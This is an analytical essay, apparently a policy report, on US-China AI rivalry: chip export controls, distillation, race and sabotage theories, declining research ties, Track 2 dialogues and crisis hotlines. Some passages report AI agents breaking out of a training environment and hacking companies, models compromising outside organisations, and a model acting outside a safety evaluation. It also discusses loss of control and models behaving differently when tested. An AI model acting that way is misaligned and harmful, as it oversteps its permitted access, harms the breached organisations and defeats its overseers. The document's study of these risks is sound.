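In September 2026, several US agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models on an "industrial scale" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The accusation came shortly before planned talks between the two governments (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

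China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. Its spokesperson said distillation was a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies had disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This amounts to denying that Chinese companies did anything wrong, but not that they learned from American models.

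If Chinese companies rely on distillation, American developers could widen the gap by blocking the accounts used for it. But they could not widen it very far while they sold their best models to the public, because Chinese developers could learn from each new release.

### Whether the controls slowed China or pushed it to adapt

The best evidence that controls slowed China comes from DeepSeek. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the attempt had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that most use of the company's models still ran on Western hardware. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

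This may be changing. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Epoch also thinks controls could help Huawei in the long run. As Chinese laboratories move more work onto its chips, they find faults that Huawei can fix, just as American laboratories have done for Nvidia.

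*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often software developers copied public code for language models to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around new export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put more emphasis on methods that save compute.

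Jin and colleagues report associations and do not claim that the controls caused these changes. The shift in research is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models then grew everywhere. The comparison around individual announcements is more convincing, since a worldwide boom would not explain why Chinese developers reacted so much more strongly in those weeks.

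Both effects are probably real. China has adapted quickly in software and open models but slowly in chips, and Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia before 2030 even if its plans succeed. The controls will therefore probably leave China with less compute for the rest of this decade than it would have had under open trade. It is harder to say how much the controls have held back Chinese models, because nobody knows how good those models would be without them.

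### Wide leads, narrow leads and parity

The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. A gap that matters little today could then look decisive to the country behind.

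They argue that the United States might lose a race for such a lead, that the race might provoke a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. They think loss of control could be by far the worst of these outcomes, because it could end in human extinction.

Like Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner saw a wide lead as protection against the last of these dangers. He argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a "healthy lead" to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object, much as Bauschard does, that China might attack first. They also doubt that Washington would use the time for safety, and warn that a monopoly on such powerful AI could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

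How much a wide American lead would frighten Beijing depends largely on whether AI could disable China's nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war underlies much of this debate, has argued that a country could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China could fall well behind in AI and still deter an attack on its territory. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

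A narrow lead gives the weaker side less reason to attack early, because it can hope to catch up. But it also keeps both sides under pressure to cut corners on safety, as Amodei fears. Each side may also misjudge its position, because governments cannot count AI power the way they count missiles. Two countries a few months apart could both believe they were ahead and expect to win a war.

Parity removes the fear of falling behind only if both sides expect it to last. If one country's AI began improving itself rapidly, that country could gain a large lead within months. Nuclear parity was more stable because a country that fell behind in warheads could still retaliate, a safeguard with no obvious equivalent in AI.

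### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI equivalent of the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to dominate the world. Because every major power could expect this response, none should make the attempt.

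The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering with a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply with cyberweapons, and finally fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought states could already do much of this. To keep the threat from causing an accidental war, they recommended that governments make clear how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

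Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage by cyberattack would be enough, and a company that kept copies of its model elsewhere could resume training afterwards. Missiles would be more reliable, but firing them would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government doing that over an activity that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

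The rival would also have to anticipate the bid for dominance. Suppose Beijing would lose 100 units if an American project succeeded, and 40 units to retaliation if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage works half the time, it is worthwhile only when Beijing thinks the project has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A Chinese government with poor intelligence might never be confident enough to act, and an American government that knew this would have little reason to hold back.

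A nuclear launch is also a single event that satellites can detect, whereas a bid for AI dominance may consist of ordinary research that gradually speeds up. Each government would have to decide for itself when the other had gone too far. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised some of the same doubts in their 2025 response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also shares some of them, proposed changes that the scheme would need before it could deter anyone.

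The theory is right that a wide lead is dangerous because the country behind has the most to gain from sabotage. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect restraint from both countries.

### Whether decoupling hides each side's progress

Governments that cannot see a rival's progress tend to plan for the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States had greatly expanded its own missile programmes by the time satellite photographs showed, in 1961, that the Soviets had only a handful.

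Outsiders can estimate roughly how many chips a data centre can hold, but it is much harder for them to tell what the chips are used for. Epoch estimated the capacity of the Horinger data centre partly from satellite pictures and its cooling equipment, but such methods cannot show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

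Decoupling in hardware probably makes it even harder for the United States to see what Chinese developers are doing. When a Chinese company rents chips from an American firm, Washington can at least order the firm to report what it knows about the customer. It has no such power over a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so it loses some information when a rule pushes Chinese developers off foreign machines.

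Chinese models have so far become easier to assess, because anyone can download the best open-weight ones and test them. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers engage with such models at similar rates. If export controls did encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights, the controls also made Chinese progress easier to follow. Beijing can see less of American progress, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret and may have stronger models that they have not released.

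Secrecy may sometimes make war less likely, because a Chinese government that could not see how far behind it was might feel no urgency to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it. The greater danger is a sudden revelation, such as a spy's report that an American laboratory has a far stronger model than anyone knew. Beijing would then have to decide how to respond before it could check whether the report was true.

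Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence came almost entirely from American organisations. If American officials act on that story and China responds by really racing, both governments will have more reason to keep their best models secret.

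## Shared research and unofficial dialogues on AI safety

Americans can test the claim that China is racing for superintelligence by asking the Chinese researchers who would have to build it. AI researchers from the two countries have long written papers together, studied in the same university departments and met at the same conferences. These ties might help prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding, because people who know how a rival's laboratories work are less likely to mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. However, no government would call off an invasion to preserve them.

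### How much joint research remains

Researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used Georgetown University data. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. But the total rose by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, according to the next edition of the Stanford figures, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

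Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers and described 2022 to 2025 as a "strategic bifurcation", with one network of researchers around each country. They dated the peak of the two countries' research partnership to 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, found the same peak across 74 critical technologies. Nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter now. The ratio of the two countries' joint output to the geometric mean of their total outputs is also close to its 2005 level.

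That measure can fall even if nobody stops working together. If each country writes 100 papers and 10 are joint, the measure is 10 per cent. If China's output then grows to 400 and the joint papers stay at 10, it drops to 5 per cent. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the internationally co-authored share of Chinese papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The drop was 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering, the reverse of what one would expect if security rules were the main cause. The growth of Chinese science probably explains much of the fall in shares, but not why ASPI's count of joint work has declined since 2019.

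American policy probably explains some of that decline. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies but mainly prosecuted academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties on grant applications. ASPI links the initiative to the fall in joint work only by timing, and the pandemic, which began soon after the 2019 peak, could also explain some of the fall.

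Better evidence comes from medicine. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied more than 113,000 American scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with other foreigners. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, and 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers. Neither study was about AI, but Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

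Fewer Chinese students are also coming to the United States. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, the number of Chinese graduate students fell from about 137,000 to 114,000, and the number of undergraduates roughly halved, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). A 2020 presidential proclamation restricts visas for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese armed forces. Consular officers have since refused applicants from several leading technical universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. But the number of Indian graduate students fell by about 34 per cent in the latest year, so policy towards China explains only part of the decline.

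### The science agreement and the NeurIPS dispute

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, and their agencies later arranged dozens of projects under it, on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but only for basic research. It no longer supports the development of critical technologies such as AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. ASPI says the new text dropped provisions encouraging ties between institutions outside government. The South China Morning Post reported that the new agreement also has stronger terms on researchers' safety and equal data sharing.

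A professor at Stanford can still write a paper with a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing, because the agreement covers only cooperation between governments. The change matters more for government laboratories. Officials might argue that some AI safety research counts as basic science, but the two governments would probably need a separate agreement before testing frontier models together.

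The ties that remain are fragile, as a dispute over the machine-learning conference NeurIPS showed in March 2026. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans at the previous year's conference. On 23 March the organisers, a foundation in San Diego, announced in a handbook that they would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included Huawei and SenseTime. Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott.

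The organisers reversed the rule four days later and apologised. NeurIPS had to exclude only people and organisations on a much narrower sanctions list, and it blamed the error on a miscommunication with its lawyers. On the day of the reversal, the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) announced that the association would stop funding scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements when researchers applied for its grants.

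The association kept to this position after the apology. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Neither government had ordered a break, but people on both sides already expected one, so a wrong link in a handbook was enough to drive researchers away.

### What contact could prevent, and what it could give away

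Researchers who meet regularly can agree on what "loss of control" and "AI incident" mean before an emergency forces officials to translate the terms in a hurry. They also learn which safety tests the other country's developers run, and whom to call if something goes wrong. *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over military force, argues that the United States also needs these ties to judge how its research compares with China's.

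Nobody has measured whether scientific contact makes war less likely. The study of air transport by Feng and colleagues comes closest, but it cannot separate the effect of scientists' travel from that of freight.

Contact can also pass on skills with military uses. Even safety research can do this, because some methods that make a model better behaved, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers, also make it more capable.

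China now depends less on foreign training for AI research skills. Nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China, according to a Hoover Institution report cited by JBizNews. Keeping Chinese students out of American universities would therefore slow Chinese AI less than it would have ten years ago.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests four tests for a joint project and applies them to four areas of research. A government should ask whether the work would advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

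| Area | Main danger | Safer way to cooperate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much compute a training run used | Partners learn about each other's chips or data-centre security, or plant a hidden flaw that lets them cheat | Develop the tools in the open and pay people who find flaws | Easier |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to favour their own companies | Write down what both sides already know | Easier |
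| Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters | A partner uses the computers to build harmful systems, or tampers with them | Share testing software instead of computers | Harder |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also help to improve it, and tests of cyber skills can reveal secrets | Start with subjects such as false or biased answers | Harder |

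In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing an accident and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

They ranked the AI topics by their judgement of risk and did not try to compare the benefits. The safest topics are not always the most useful. Both governments worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, but a test for those abilities is among the hardest to share. A common definition of an AI incident is much safer to negotiate, but neither government could use it to determine whether a particular model was dangerous.

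At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, experts disagreed about where AI dialogue should start (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, preferred standards and guidelines. Bucknall and colleagues' ranking supports Lewis's preference, though they think rivals could study the general science of testing without revealing much. Sheehan's second topic seems to belong to that science, because it concerns whether a test can be trusted rather than how to build a stronger model.

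### What the unofficial dialogues have achieved

Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. One of them, David Edelman, said that people outside government can explore ideas that officials are free to adopt or disown. The other, Ryan Hass, said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others suddenly made progress.

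Neither man named a policy that had begun in the dialogue. In November 2024, after five years of these meetings, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments had their own reasons to agree. The influence of unofficial talks is hard to prove because they are deniable, which is also what makes them useful.

Hass suggested that unofficial meetings could reveal differences in the two sides' expectations before diplomats meet. He called the Biden administration's AI talks with China "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations.

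The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which leading Chinese and Western scientists began in 2023, have been more specific in public. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. A later meeting in Venice called for research on verification, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues judge easier to share. (Some of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.)

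The red lines are not binding. In September 2026, Amodei described unrequested attacks by OpenAI's agents that crossed, or came close to crossing, the red line on cyberattacks. But some of the scientists have also worked on projects that governments support. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped start the dialogues, led an international report on AI safety that involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. That report grew out of a British government summit, so it cannot be credited to the dialogues.

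Unofficial groups can sometimes agree on a text while relations are tense. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from a meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, the same week that Trump and Xi settled their trade dispute in Busan.

China-US Focus criticized AI dialogues for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy or the armed forces, and few from science or industry. The foreign policy and military participants may know which officials to persuade, but they cannot easily explain how a company would detect a model that had escaped its controls.

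Participants in the talks can also disclose too much. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned that they might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. Revealing capabilities could prevent a misjudgement, but it could also alarm Beijing if the American lead were larger than expected.

In early 2026 two Chinese policy figures called for more cooperation, according to Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina. Zhao Hai, of a state research academy, called at Davos for official AI talks to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged joint work on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. That September the United States and China agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue. Unofficial contacts may have contributed to the agreement, but so may alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks, which had grown that summer.

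### Scientists in the Cold War

The best-known precedent is Pugwash, a series of meetings between Western and Soviet scientists that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Over several years, American participants argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race by giving each side a reason to build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected this argument in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. The scientists probably helped to change Soviet minds, though the high cost of missile defences also made a limit attractive.

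A later exchange had a clearer effect. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors on its territory. Two years later the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control agreements.

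The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded when these exchanges took place, so talks on AI safety could continue even if the chip trade stopped completely. The exchanges needed political permission, however, and Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged the 1986 monitoring on the Soviet side, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Talks with China also depend heavily on its leadership. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that a "green light from the top" in Beijing mattered even if the first talks were limited.

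AI scientists face a difficulty that the Pugwash physicists did not, because private companies employ most of the people who build frontier models. Many of the physicists had worked on nuclear weapons for their governments. An American professor may know little about an unreleased OpenAI model, and a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to discuss its failures with foreigners.

### What each side can learn without meeting

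Much of the research is still public. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that a selection of conferences in 2025 accepted 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones on responsible AI, a field that includes safety. In 2024 they had accepted 322 Chinese papers and 788 American ones. American researchers can therefore read far more Chinese safety work than they could a few years ago, and they can also test China's open-weight models.

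Published papers and model weights leave out much of what a government would want to know in an emergency. Testing a downloaded model may show that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not whether its developer has a stronger unreleased version or who has the authority to shut that version down. Researchers also seldom publish their failures, though a near miss at one company could be the most useful warning for another.

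Chinese researchers cannot download the leading American models, so they depend more on conferences and personal contacts. The visa rules and the boycott of NeurIPS have made these ties harder to maintain.

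## AI talks and crisis hotlines while controls tighten

Direct talks between governments about AI matter most for unplanned wars, such as one that begins with a collision at sea or a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent. To contain such an incident, governments need a crisis channel, a standing line or procedure for urgent contact between them or their armed forces. If chip controls led Beijing to close these channels, decoupling would make accidents more dangerous, whatever its effect on the cost of war. So far, the two governments have kept meeting soon after new controls, and when Beijing has cut contact, it has mostly been because of Taiwan or military incidents.

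### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, and a State Department official led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

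A week before the talks, Washington revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the talks Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. These measures did not prevent the meeting, but they may have made it less useful, since Beijing wanted to discuss US restrictions and Washington did not.

The two presidents achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own summaries, so neither can easily deny it. Washington gave up little, because keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions was already American policy. The affirmation covers only the final decision. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still decide whether to retaliate, but based on a false alarm.

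### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. According to an essay from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the summit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, were less certain what the new channels would achieve.

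AI incidents that summer gave both governments more reason to talk. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei broke out of their training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

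On 20 September, Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent described this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but their texts differed in small ways. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) said the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) said they had agreed to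 establish an "AI Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026".

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference could cause confusion, because outside the US government "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans, and most AI incidents will not involve such systems.

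The two governments' texts agree on the main points, unlike their accounts of the 2025 trade deal in Busan. The Chinese text adds that the armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

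On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington then released its rule on remote access to chips shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that it was still to come, and that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, no reports had emerged that the exchange had happened or that the channel was working. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen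 as the exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue.

### The pledge on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced what sounded like a larger agreement than the one in Lima. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which is a narrower promise. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but might comply with the second.

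The Chinese account does not confirm either version. According to the Xinhua report carried by China Military, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI always under human control. The report mentions no agreement about military decisions. Xi may have agreed to one privately, or Bessent may have treated a general remark as a commitment. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the pledge is weaker than the one made in Lima. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

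The two governments would also have to agree on what "involved" means. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and one officer has eight hours to approve them, the officer has about 29 seconds for each. The officer is involved in every decision but can usually do little more than accept the system's proposals.

### When nobody answered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. The equipment works, but Chinese officials have often chosen not to use it.

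| Date | What stopped | Reason or trigger | Last major chip rule before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | China's president took a week to accept a call from President Clinton, and China suspended military contacts | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | None comparable |
| April 2001 | Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for about 12 hours | The collision near Hainan | None comparable |
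| August 2022 | China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | None comparable |
| February 2023 | China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Four months earlier |
| May 2023 | A new Chinese defence minister refused a meeting in Singapore | American sanctions on him personally | Almost eight months earlier |
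| July 2024 | China halted talks on nuclear arms control | American arms sales to Taiwan | Nine months earlier |

In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington called it an accident, but according to Lim and Kok, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts to explain. Chinese officials seldom speak to foreigners in a crisis before the party leadership has settled on a position, so an American who calls in the first hours may find nobody authorised to answer. Some Chinese officials also distrust crisis lines because they think the American military would take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China if the two sides could easily resolve an accident.

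Chinese officials left American calls unanswered during the crises of 1999 and 2001, even though trade between the two countries was growing quickly and China was negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization. Those negotiations did give both governments a reason to repair relations afterwards, and they agreed terms for Chinese membership six months after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade.

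The United States, like China, has withheld contact as a punishment. In February 2023, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States.

Biden and Xi restored most military contacts when they met in California on 15 November 2023. Their top generals spoke the following month, and their defence ministers in April 2024. When Beijing halted the arms control talks that July, it left the military channels open. In September 2024 it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific.

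### Whether a technology control has ever closed a channel

None of the triggers in the table was a technology control. The sanctions behind the 2023 refusal come closest. In 2018 Washington penalised the Chinese armed forces' procurement department and its head, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian fighter jets and missiles. The penalties barred the department from receiving American export licences. China recalled its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponed talks between the two countries' military staffs. In 2023, when Li was defence minister, Beijing refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions remained. Beijing was therefore protesting partly against an export restriction, but Washington had imposed it to punish dealings with Russia, not to slow Chinese technology.

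This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the episodes came before the October 2022 controls and so could not have been responses to them. Even if chip controls caused one closure in three, there would still be a 30 per cent chance that they caused none of the three later ones. Beijing may also have reasons it does not state, since Taiwan is a more respectable ground for breaking off talks than anger over chips.

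The timing of meetings suggests that technology controls do not regularly close official channels. Biden and Xi met in Bali 38 days after Washington announced the controls of October 2022, and their defence ministers met in Cambodia the following week. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and begin AI talks 29 days after Washington extended the controls to Nvidia's slower chips. They met in Lima within days of the order that stopped TSMC's shipments of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

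The two countries' armed forces also kept talking in November 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Officers from both countries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, after the remote-access rule came out. They reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

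The timing is limited evidence, because governments plan summits months ahead and are reluctant to cancel them. Washington may also hold back measures it thinks would derail a meeting, as Trump suggested his commerce secretary had done over Megaspeed. The controls that appear just before summits would then be the ones officials expected Beijing to tolerate.

After Beijing announced broad restrictions on rare earth exports in October 2025, Trump wrote that there seemed to be "no reason" to meet Xi in South Korea. The two met in Busan only after negotiators had outlined a truce. A sudden export control that threatens whole industries may therefore endanger contact between leaders in a way that a long-expected chip rule does not.

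Beijing has usually answered chip controls by restricting trade rather than contact. Decoupling could change this if it left Beijing with little trade to restrict, because cutting off contact would then be one of its few peaceful ways to show anger. But China cut off talks in August 2022 even though it had plenty of trade with the United States to restrict, which suggests that it chose to cut talks because losing them would hurt it less than losing trade.

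### What keeps the talks going

Bessent's own explanation was that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries, and he called the frequency of their meetings historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump went further in Shenzhen, telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

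The longer record supports this view. Leaders' meetings restored military contacts in 2023 and produced the AI talks of 2024 and 2026, while disputes over Taiwan caused the widest break in contacts. Xinhua reported that Xi asked Washington at the Shenzhen meeting to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and that Trump said the United States did not support the island's independence. If a later president approved a large arms sale to Taiwan or sent a senior official to Taipei, the AI dialogue could end even if US chip policy were generous. Both governments would also need these channels most when relations between the two leaders broke down, but channels that depend on those relations are most likely to fail then.

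Trade consultations nevertheless give the two governments a forum for discussing AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy lead those consultations. In 2024, diplomats and security officials met in Geneva specifically to discuss AI, but they did not meet again. Tariffs and soybeans have to be discussed every few months, so officials who are already meeting can easily add AI to the agenda.

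The AI dialogue is hosted by the trade consultations, so it would lose its forum if the trade truce lapsed in January and the consultations collapsed. Trade officials also have no authority over warships or military computer networks.

A crisis line, like the scientific exchanges of the Cold War, does not need trade to support it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive and decode. Fear of nuclear war was enough to make the two governments agree on a direct teleprinter link the following June. Trade therefore provides a convenient setting for the AI dialogue but is probably not necessary for it, although no AI scare has yet been comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

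The talks may also survive because they avoid the hardest subject. According to Stanciuc, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc notes are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out lets Washington tighten a rule without breaking a promise made in the talks, and lets Beijing attend without appearing to accept the rule. When news of the planned dialogue emerged in July, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would also tighten its controls further, according to Asia Times (2026).

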